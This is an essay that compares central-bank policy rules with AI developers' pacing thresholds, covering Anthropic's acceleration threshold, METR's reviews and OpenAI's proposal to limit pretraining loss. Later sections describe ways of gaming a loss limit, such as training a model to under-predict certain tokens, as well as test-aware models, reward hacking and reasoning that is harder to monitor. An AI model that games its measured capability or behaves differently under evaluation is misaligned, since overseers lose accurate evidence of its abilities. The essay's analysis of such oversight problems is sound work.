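A rule with a well-placed trigger can still prompt action too late if policy works slowly. Suppose inflation is rising by half a point a quarter, and higher interest rates have no effect on it for a year. If a committee waits until inflation reaches 3 per cent, inflation will reach 5 per cent before the decision has any effect. To stop inflation at 3 per cent, the committee has to act when it is at 1 per cent. Central banks therefore set interest rates largely by where they expect inflation to be in a year or two.

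But such a forecast depends on quantities that the committee cannot observe. In the inflation equation that Laubach and Williams use, each quarter adds k × (output gap) to inflation. If the gap stays the same, the forecast for n quarters ahead is:

forecast inflation = inflation now + n × k × (estimated gap)

With k at 0.1 and an estimated gap of 2 per cent, the one-year-ahead forecast is 0.8 points above current inflation. If the true gap is zero, the entire 0.8 points is error, and the committee raises rates unnecessarily.

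The committee could instead assume that inflation will stay where it is. That assumption is wrong by n × k × (true gap), while the forecast is wrong by n × k × (error in the estimated gap). Real-time errors in the gap have been about as large as the gap itself, so the two methods should be about equally inaccurate. In 2001, Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian found that over the previous 15 years, US forecasts based on unemployment had predicted the next year's inflation no better than assuming it would equal the last year's. Forecasters also have evidence that does not depend on natural rates, such as wage agreements and energy prices, so this is an argument against relying on the gap, not against forecasting in general.

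### The Federal Reserve gives up half of its rule

In December 2015 the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate even though inflation was well below its 2 per cent target. Unemployment had fallen to 5 per cent, close to the committee's estimate of u*, and the committee expected inflation to follow. It raised the rate eight more times by the end of 2018. Unemployment kept falling, to 3.5 per cent, and inflation stayed near or below the target. Between 2012 and 2020 the committee's median estimate of u* fell from about 5.5 per cent to 4.1 per cent.

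In August 2020 the committee revised its statement of strategy to say that it would respond to "shortfalls" of employment from its maximum level, where it had previously aimed to reduce "deviations". High employment would no longer be a reason to raise rates unless there were also signs of unwanted inflation. In terms of Taylor's formula, the committee would still cut the rate by a point when output was 2 per cent below its sustainable level, but would no longer add a point when output seemed to be 2 per cent above it.

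The committee also said that after a long period of low inflation it would aim for inflation moderately above 2 per cent for a time. In September it promised to keep its rate near zero until employment had reached its maximum and inflation had reached 2 per cent and was on course to exceed it. This meant waiting for observed effects before raising the rate. The committee had reasons to think waiting would do little harm, since its estimates of u* had been too high for years and the public expected inflation to stay low.

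### Who was to blame for the delay

US consumer prices rose by 9.1 per cent in the year to June 2022, the fastest rate in four decades. The Federal Reserve first raised its interest rate in March 2022, when inflation was 7.9 per cent and unemployment was 3.8 per cent, according to the latest figures.

Gauti Eggertsson and Donald Kohn, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, argued in 2023 that the new strategy had contributed to this delay. It had ruled out pre-emptive rate increases, and the September 2020 promise required two conditions to be met when inflation alone was already a problem. But Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard found that most of the early surge came from energy prices, food prices and shortages, and that the tight labour market became important only later. The European Central Bank has no comparable employment goal, yet it waited until July 2022 to raise rates, when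 euro-area inflation was above 8 per cent.

The strategy probably lengthened the delay, but a committee that acted on its own forecasts would have been late too. In June 2021 the median member expected inflation of 3.4 per cent that year and 2.1 per cent in 2022, but inflation in 2022 was nearly 6 per cent. Observed inflation would have been a better guide. By the Federal Reserve's preferred measure, it was already about 4 per cent in mid-2021. With r* at 0.5 per cent and output 2 per cent below its sustainable level, Taylor's formula gives an interest rate of 0.5 + 4 + 1 − 1, or 4.5 per cent, while the actual rate was close to zero. The committee had promised to wait for inflation, but after inflation rose, it relied on a forecast that the rise would soon fade.

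In August 2025 the committee removed the word "shortfalls" and the aim of overshooting the inflation target. Powell said that people had not always understood the word as intended, and that the committee had never meant to permanently rule out pre-emptive action. In the new statement, the committee still says that employment can exceed real-time estimates of its maximum without necessarily endangering price stability. It still distrusts those estimates, but it dropped the wording that seemed to forbid acting on them.

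### Anthropic rewrites a threshold

Anthropic has faced a similar choice over the pace of its own research. The fear is that AI could speed up the research that produces better AI until people can no longer test each model before the next one arrives. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company added a threshold meant to detect this in October 2024. In March 2025 it split the threshold into a lower level, at which AI could fully automate entry-level research, and a higher one for dramatic acceleration.

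On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the lower capability threshold, but acknowledged in the same statement that this was becoming hard to establish. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have needed to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing their own goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic published a sabotage report that day covering similar ground, without conceding that the model had crossed the threshold.

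Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The new test for acceleration was whether AI could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the rate of AI progress, and on 2 April Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of progress. If, for example, progress rose with the square root of researchers' work and the square root of computing power, doubling researchers' productivity alone would speed up progress by only 41 per cent. Anthropic said on its website that the April edit did not significantly change the policy's substance, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to match its original intent.

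Anthropic changed the wording again on 8 July so that the threshold would not count cases where AI only prevents a slowdown. For example, if AI progress would have fallen to half its old pace without help from AI, but AI tools kept it at the old pace, progress would be twice as fast as otherwise with no visible acceleration. Anthropic excluded such cases because the trend might simply continue, and the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. It conceded that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize".

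Under the July version, acceleration meets the threshold only if all of these hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.
- The pace is also twice the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- Automation of research or engineering plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

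The last condition is always a forecast, and the first can be one.

### METR questions the evidence

Anthropic's February risk report concluded that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. In its May review, METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument for it. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the model, but METR thought this provided little evidence because few people had answered, the answer options were coarse, and the framing of the questions could have affected the replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. It had considered full automation of research but overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before that point.

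METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* accepted the report's conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a whole field. This evidence came from observed effects, and none of it existed when Anthropic had to decide. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. After Anthropic proposed changes, METR updated its review but still found the report's support for the conclusion inadequate.

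Meanwhile, model tests were becoming less informative. In June METR (2026) ran a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged the model roughly on trend, and probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Data on how staff worked were also hard to interpret. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that the lines of code each engineer contributed per day had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

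### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covered the company's models up to mid-July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code added to Anthropic's production systems. The company still rated the risk from automated research as low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written on 15 August, found noticeably less conviction behind that rating because models had saturated the best task-based tests.

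In the public report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less definite in the private version that METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2.

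On 1 September, Anthropic again called the risk low in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. It said the model was well below the level of the company's human researchers and was accelerating research in line with current trends. METR's outside tests were consistent with that. But being on trend is weak reassurance when the trend itself may have become too steep.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

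METR had by then begun a much closer investigation. From 12 August to 29 October its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time workers, examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to models and free use of them (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

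In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measurement was the growth of Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table gives the figures as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

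| Basis | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

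METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. According to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not extend to messier work.

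Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate safety concern as well as a commercial one. METR listed the important kinds of evidence it could not discuss, and said much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The full data might therefore not settle the matter.

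### Had July's models already crossed?

On the same day, METR published its review of the August risk report, which called the risk low but said it was plausible that the threshold had been crossed by mid-July. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in Anthropic's private report implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2". But Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed at that time.

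The dispute over July is only partly a revision in the economists' sense, because METR took the 1.97 from figures Anthropic already had in August. METR mainly objected to how Anthropic had described those figures. The errors are too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's later interval for the index implies a chance of roughly 40 per cent that the pace had more than doubled. A developer that waits for better than even odds would not act on that chance. A developer that considers a missed crossing twice as harmful as a false alarm would act, because its trigger is 33 per cent.

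Those odds concern the increase over the earlier pace, but Anthropic's policy also includes a comparison with the pace it would expect without AI. On METR's central figures, the index was growing at 1.9 times its old rate, and AI accounted for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9. Without AI, the index would have grown at about 1.18 times its old rate, so the actual pace was only 1.6 times the pace without AI. To reach twice the pace without AI, with the same 80 per cent share, the index would have to grow at about 2.7 times its old rate, which is just inside METR's interval. If AI was already helping in the earlier period, the required rate would be lower. The calculation supports the researchers who leaned towards no crossing, but it depends heavily on the 80 per cent share, which METR called a guess.

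Not everyone at METR agreed. Ajeya Cotra, who works there but was describing her own reading of her colleagues' report, wrote that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed already. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes her and considers the acceleration obvious. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, the loop described above.)

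### A threshold met by models that did not exist yet

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it also had to describe its risks to investors. On 26 October it warned them that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the 10 November version, it said it had determined that the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

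The day before, Anthropic had published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which judged, with uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. The card included observations by METR (2026), dated 23 September, that the model was a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers but was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. These observations were out of date by the time the card appeared, because METR was already directing readers to its newer assessment, which drew on far more internal information.

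In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected strongly to the finding on Mythos 5.2, which came only days after METR had reported an acceleration of about 1.9. In Anthropic's defence, the two statements are about different things, since a model may be far from replacing the research staff while the company expects its successors to double the pace of progress. Anthropic also called the finding uncertain and said in the filing that it was still assessing the data. But someone who read only the card would not have learned that the company was about to declare the threshold met.

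The type of document may also have mattered. Companies describe risks broadly in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from later claims that they misled investors, which gives them a reason to declare a threshold met early. That reason does not apply to a system card, and reporting that a new model has crossed a threshold is awkward on the day the model is released.

### What followed from the determination

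Nothing in Anthropic's policy required it to stop training or withdraw a model. The company's own plan for this threshold has several parts:

- ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-equipped attackers
- central records of all critical AI development, which AI searches for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or by AI systems
- systematic tests of its models' behaviour, including deliberate attempts to fool the tests
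- an internal team that finds ways around its safeguards better than the outsiders it pays to look for them
- risk reports on all of this, with at least one independent reviewer

Some of this work was already under way. For example, Anthropic had launched the security research projects by April. Its non-binding recommendations for the industry also call for a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe.

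Anthropic must delay in only two narrow cases. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The second is when all the competitors with such models can make that argument and Anthropic cannot yet match their safety measures.

The policy is less clear about external review. Anthropic must obtain an external review whenever a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that it has concluded crosses the threshold. A determination about future models does not necessarily mean that any existing model counts as crossing it. In the November filing, though, Anthropic deleted an earlier statement that it had designated none of its current models as exceeding the threshold. It said it was still evaluating what the determination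 implied and would publish more. METR reviewed the August report even though Anthropic had not then concluded that any model had crossed the threshold, which shows that Anthropic was willing to do more than the policy required.

### When a forecast should count

The strongest argument for Anthropic's "observe or expect" wording is that a capability index measures the results of research done months earlier. Suppose the normal pace is 16.4 points a year, as in the baseline for Mythos Preview, and the scores at the start and end of a period each have a standard error of 2 points. A doubled pace then takes about four months to produce a gain that is clearly distinguishable from noise. If six more months pass between the research and the finished model, Anthropic learns of the doubling ten months after it began, when its researchers have made twenty months' worth of progress at the normal pace.

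People outside the company learn even later, because they see only released models. Mowshowitz notes that from the public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The unreleased models made that argument hard to defend.

Forecasts have also been wrong. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. A trigger based on those forecasts would not have fired, much as the Federal Reserve's inflation forecast of 2.1 per cent gave it no reason to act in 2021. A forecast of AI progress also depends on an estimate of the current pace, so an error in that estimate carries into the forecast, just as an error in the estimated output gap carries into an inflation forecast.

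A developer can limit the damage by letting forecasts bring safeguards forward but never postpone them. The developer acts if the observed pace of progress reaches the trigger, even if it expects progress to slow again, and also acts if only the forecast reaches the trigger. This produces more false alarms, which are acceptable for measures such as better record-keeping and outside review but harder to justify for a long halt. A central bank could not use this one-sided rule, because needless rate increases put people out of work.

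People also have to be able to check the forecast at some point. Anyone can compare the Federal Reserve's June 2021 projections with what happened, because the committee published them at the time. The staff's confidential forecasts become public after about five years. Anthropic removed some material from METR's assessment, including the forecasts for future models. Its reason for keeping them secret weakens as those models age, so it could give METR each forecast and agree on a date, perhaps a year later, when METR may publish it beside the result.

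## What happens when an indicator becomes a limit

METR used the growth of Anthropic's capability index as evidence of how fast the company was advancing. If a regulator had capped the index's annual rise, Anthropic would have had a reason to keep its score down, and the index would have become worse evidence of the company's progress.

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it for control, which economists call Goodhart's law. A year later Robert Lucas made a related point about forecasts, known as the Lucas critique. Economists predict the effects of a new policy from past data, but people's behaviour in those data depended partly on the old policy and may change with it. Suppose firms have learnt that the central bank always brings inflation back to 2 per cent. They ignore temporary rises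 in inflation when they set prices, and an economist who studies the data concludes that such rises fade by themselves. If the bank relies on that finding and stops responding, firms will start raising prices in anticipation of further inflation, and the rises will no longer fade.

Goodhart's law describes an indicator that stops tracking what policymakers care about. The Lucas critique describes a prediction that fails because the policy itself changes behaviour, whether or not anyone has targeted an indicator. Goodhart's law can hold even when behaviour doesn't change. For example, if a thermostat keeps a house at 20 degrees whatever the weather, the household's records will show no link between fuel use and indoor temperature, even though the fuel heats the house.

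### The money-supply targets

Goodhart had the money supply in mind. Total spending in an economy equals the stock of money multiplied by its velocity, the number of times a year that people spend the average pound or dollar. In growth rates, this is approximately:

growth in spending = growth in money + growth in velocity

If velocity is predictable, a central bank that controls money also controls spending, and it needs no estimate of the output gap or r*. The velocity of M1, the US measure of cash and current accounts, had risen by about 3 per cent a year since the early 1950s. Banks could count deposits within weeks. British experience also seemed to support the idea, since a broad measure of money grew by about a quarter a year in 1972 and 1973, and inflation passed 25 per cent in 1975.

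Britain began publishing targets in 1976, soon settling on sterling M3, which covered cash and most bank deposits in pounds. For much of the period from 1973 to 1980, the Bank of England also penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast, a control known as the corset. Banks avoided the penalty by guaranteeing short-term IOUs issued by companies that wanted loans. Investors bought these safe assets instead of making deposits, so the companies got their money without sterling M3 rising. When the government removed the corset in June 1980, this business returned to the banks' books, and sterling M3 jumped by about 5 per cent in July alone.

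The government had just announced a target range of 7 to 11 per cent for sterling M3 growth that year, but sterling M3 grew by nearly 20 per cent. Judged by the target, policy was far too loose. But interest rates had reached 17 per cent, the pound was strong and unemployment was rising steeply. Inflation fell from 18 per cent in 1980 to below 5 per cent in 1983. The government suspended the target in 1985 and set none for broad money in 1987.

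In October 1979, the US Federal Reserve began to control money growth much more closely and let interest rates rise as far as necessary, briefly to about 20 per cent. Inflation came down. But from 1981 a new law let banks across the country pay interest on current accounts, so people began to keep savings in accounts that counted as M1. Falling interest rates then made it cheaper to hold money. Velocity fell in 1982 after three decades of growth. If money grows by 5 per cent, spending grows by about 8 per cent when velocity rises by 3 per cent, but by only about 2 per cent when velocity falls by 3 per cent. The Federal Reserve played down M1 from late 1982 and stopped setting a target for it in 1987.

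Only the British banks were gaming the measure. To tell gaming from ordinary structural change, one can ask whether the link would have broken if nobody had used the indicator as a limit. Without the corset, British banks would have had little reason to move lending off their books, but American savers would have wanted interest on their current accounts whatever the Federal Reserve was targeting. Better policing or a tighter definition might have helped against gaming, but would have done nothing about the structural change.

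Targets do not always fail. Germany's central bank announced targets for money growth from the mid-1970s until 1998 and had one of the best inflation records in the world. It missed those targets about half the time, because it was willing to explain a miss instead of forcing money growth back into range.

### A limit on prediction error

AI developers now face a proposal of this kind. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge quantity of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to teach it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts tokens after the first stage. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester takes the probability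 the model gave to "chocolate" after the first three words, calculates its negative natural logarithm, and averages the results over many tokens. A probability of 50 per cent gives a loss of 0.69, and 10 per cent gives 2.30.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed loss, which can also be expressed as perplexity, as a shared measure for safety standards. He argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly use an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, so new and surprising capabilities appear mainly when prediction improves, whether people or AI systems do the research. Loss is also practical because it is a single number, it doesn't saturate as quickly as a benchmark, and developers can measure it before they begin reinforcement learning.

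OpenAI published its own loss figures, measured on code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). These losses mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37 per cent, and the model at 0.76 gave it 47 per cent.

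Most of the improvement is recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. OpenAI's strongest internal model in November had a loss of 0.732. Its successors would reach 0.7 in about two and a half months at the recent pace, or about a year and a half at the old one.

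*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes OpenAI's proposal, under which developers would agree on a limit "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross it until they reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They would then set the next limit.

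*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledged. Companies' losses are hard to compare, loss is far removed from tests of what a model can do, it doesn't reflect advances made after pretraining, and nobody knows its minimum. Text is never fully predictable, so loss cannot fall to zero, and as models approach the unknown minimum, a small fall could mean a large gain in ability or hardly any. Choosing the limit would also be hard. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

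### Same loss, different ability

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own losses and called the measure an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that the measure ignores reinforcement learning. The table gives figures from his charts, as reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

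| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

(The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so readers can compare losses only within a company.)

From GPT-4o to o3, loss fell by 0.002, about a month's progress at OpenAI's old pace, while the capability score rose by 22 points, about 16 months' progress at the baseline pace of 16.4 points a year. If the danger level had been a score of 145 and developers had agreed on a loss limit of 0.89, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5, a false alarm, and let o3 through, a missed crossing. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan concludes that a low loss usually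 means a model is at least fairly capable, but a high loss does not mean it is weak. A limit meant to keep models below a danger level works only if models with a high loss are reliably weak.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, a pseudonymous writer notes that the frontier's growth on the Epoch index roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models such as o1 arrived. Developers had found a new way to improve models, much as American banks had found a new kind of account. No one was gaming loss at the time, because no one had proposed to limit it.

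Loss tracks capability much better while the training method stays roughly the same. 凤凰网 gives loss and capability scores for seven Anthropic models from June to November 2026, three of them unreleased. In 20 of the 21 pairs, the model with the lower loss also has the higher capability score. This is only modest support for Pachocki, because any two measures that improve month by month will agree fairly often, and the link between money and spending was just as reliable before 1981. OpenAI's recent figures are less encouraging. 凤凰网 reports METR's finding that improvement in OpenAI's capability scores did not speed up nearly as much as improvement in its loss.

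Training compute, which some laws already use as a threshold, has the same weakness. According to Faisal, most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53. Better algorithms were enough to keep these models below the threshold, so Anthropic did not need to evade it.

### How to look worse on purpose

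Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily raise their measured loss. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would give every word containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss would be infinite.

In a version that would be harder to spot, a developer could train a model with a loss of 0.70 to give one token in every hundred a probability of 0.1 per cent instead of 50 per cent. Each of those tokens would add 6.2 to the total loss, raising the average by 0.062, to about 0.76. Measured by its loss, the model would be back at the level of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November.

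Developers can raise a model's measured loss without intending to cheat. 凤凰网 lists several of Kaplan's examples, including changing how training steps shrink near the end of pretraining, using a different training objective, and testing on data in a format the model has not learnt. Each can make loss look worse without weakening the finished model. Customers don't pay for low loss, so raising it costs the company almost nothing. To lower its score on a capability index, by contrast, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the product.

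Even an honestly reported figure depends on how a company splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. If two equally good models each have a total loss of 90 on a passage, the one that splits it into 100 tokens averages 0.90 per token and the one that splits it into 130 averages 0.69. Measuring loss per character would solve this, but the companies would also need to measure it on the same text.

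Larsen and colleagues still think a loss limit is harder to game than a promise to write an adequate safety case, because it at least refers to a concrete number. They think such a limit would be good, though weaker than other proposals for slowing development.

### Where the effort would go

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning on smaller, cheaper pretrained models. Companies might even move ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where it would not count toward the limit. British banks similarly moved lending outside the definition of sterling M3.

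One estimate shows how much progress a limit might leave untouched. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 whose weights anyone can download. He measured the loss of each pretrained model, adjusted for differences in tokens, and fitted:

capability score = constant − b × loss + c × release date

The coefficient c, the yearly gain among models with the same loss, was 6.9 points (95 per cent interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so capability at fixed loss grew 52 per cent as fast as the capability of those models (interval 35 to 75 per cent). The result was much the same whether he measured loss on code, web pages or other text, which partly answers the complaint that OpenAI had used only code.

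If the estimate applied to the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. A gain of 20 points would take about 35 months instead of 18, with an interval of 24 to 52 months. Ivanov does not assume that the estimate applies to them, and he points out that halving the pace might still be worthwhile.

The Lucas critique applies here because Ivanov's estimate is based on models from companies that faced no limit and were free to improve both stages of training. Under a limit, the money and researchers now devoted to pretraining would move to the later stage, and progress at fixed loss could speed up. It could instead slow down if some of the past gains came from imitating stronger closed models, which the limit would also hold back. Ivanov is least sure about the case where later training becomes the only way to improve models.

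Kaplan also argues that heavy reinforcement learning is the more dangerous route. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a flaw in the rewards of even one can teach a model to raise its score in unintended ways. Among four recent Claude models that went through this stage together, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less in automated audits. Misbehavior scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest.

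The evidence comes from only four models, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. The largest model also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it than in use. Economic data have no close counterpart to this problem, because although people may react to an unemployment figure, the figure itself cannot react. Kaplan also concedes that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. He expects better pretraining to improve the monitors as well.

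Kaplan has an interest in the outcome because any common limit would bind Anthropic. But the comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 uses OpenAI's own loss figures, and it is enough to rule out a limit on loss alone.

### Several measures, secret tests and outsiders

Pachocki did not propose relying on loss alone. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A limit on the index would have caught o3. It would also reduce the incentive to shift effort to later training, because the index counts those gains.

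However, different measures can point to different conclusions. In 1980, sterling M3, the broad measure of money that the British government targeted, was overshooting its target, while narrower measures were growing slowly, which suggested that policy was tight. Developers who adopt several limits should agree beforehand whether reaching any one of them is enough reason to stop. Otherwise, a company near a limit can choose the measure that suits it.

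The commercial argument for the index is also weaker for models that a company never sells. A developer could understate an internal model's score without losing a customer, and internal models are the most likely to speed up its research.

Keeping test questions secret works well against a company that wants a high score, since it cannot train on questions it has not seen. Under a limit, the company wants a low score. Secrecy stops it from deliberately failing particular questions, but it can still make a model's predictions less confident on all text, which raises the model's loss on any secret test. Someone with access to the model itself could counter this by training it briefly on ordinary text and reporting the lowest loss reached. That training would probably undo the Z trick too.

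Outside evaluators could do this work if companies let them. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to embedded evaluators with access similar to that of their own staff, 凤凰网 reports. Such evaluators could catch false numbers, but the British banks under the corset did not need to report false numbers, because their lending was legal and fell outside the definition. If an evaluator finds that a company has moved its gains into a stage of training that the limit does not cover, the finding can only help if somebody has the authority to change the limit.

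## Changing the threshold as opposed to revising the estimate

Anyone with the authority to tighten a limit can usually loosen it too, and outsiders may mistake a looser limit for evidence that the model is safer. Suppose a company's policy requires it to delay any model that scores 100 or more on a scale of dangerous capability. Its newest model scores 102, but the company releases it a month later. The company may have revised its estimate to 97 after running better tests. It may have raised the threshold to 105. Or it may have kept both numbers and changed what happens when a model reaches the threshold, so that a model scoring 100 or more needs a published report instead of a delay.

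Only the revised estimate is evidence about the model. (Moving the trigger counts here as redefining the threshold.)

Central banking has clear cases of all three. The Federal Reserve revised an estimate when it lowered its figure for u* between 2012 and 2020. The British government redefined the goal in December 2003, when it replaced its 2.5 per cent inflation target with a 2 per cent target on a different price index. The Federal Reserve changed the required response in 2020, when it stopped treating high employment as a reason to raise rates.

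### Why a good rule looks bad on the day

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, explained why a well-meaning and well-informed policymaker may still abandon a sensible rule. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build dams to protect houses there. If people believe it, they build elsewhere. But once houses stand on the plain, dams become the sensible choice, and people who foresee this build there anyway.

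A central bank has the same difficulty with inflation. If firms and unions believe its promise to keep inflation low, they agree wages on that basis. The bank could then raise employment by allowing a little extra inflation, which would make labour cheaper. Firms and unions can foresee this temptation, so they agree higher wages from the start, and inflation rises without any gain in employment. Economists call such a promise time-inconsistent because keeping it is the best plan in advance but not when the time comes, even if nothing unexpected has happened.

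An AI developer can also end up in this position. Suppose it expects a model to cross a threshold in a year, and its product teams could build the safeguards before then at a cost of 2. Releasing the model without safeguards would cause expected harm of 6, which the company counts in full. Delaying the release while the teams build them would cost 10.

The company would like a rule that forbids release without safeguards, because teams that believe the rule will build the safeguards in time. But the teams would rather spend the money on new features. If they doubt the rule, no safeguards are ready when the model crosses the threshold. The company then releases the model anyway, because it loses 6 by releasing it and would lose 10 by withholding it. The teams were right to doubt the rule, and the company loses 6 instead of the 2 it would have lost with safeguards in place.

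Anthropic's experience suggests that the incentive is real. The company says one success of its earlier policy was its "forcing function", the pressure to have safeguards ready in time.

### Rules written in ignorance

The argument for binding rules depends on the rule being a good one. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help. The company had included this threshold partly to have something in place while it learned more about the threats. A year later it decided that the ability, at the level it had specified, did not call for those safeguards, so keeping the rule would have meant requiring safeguards it considered unnecessary.

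To include this risk in the example, let q be the chance that the rule is badly drawn, so that obeying it delays a harmless model, for a loss of 10. The average loss is then 2(1 − q) + 10q with a rigid rule and 6(1 − q) without a believable rule. The rigid rule is better as long as q is below about 29 per cent. For a policy written in 2023, when no company had tried one before, q could easily have been higher.

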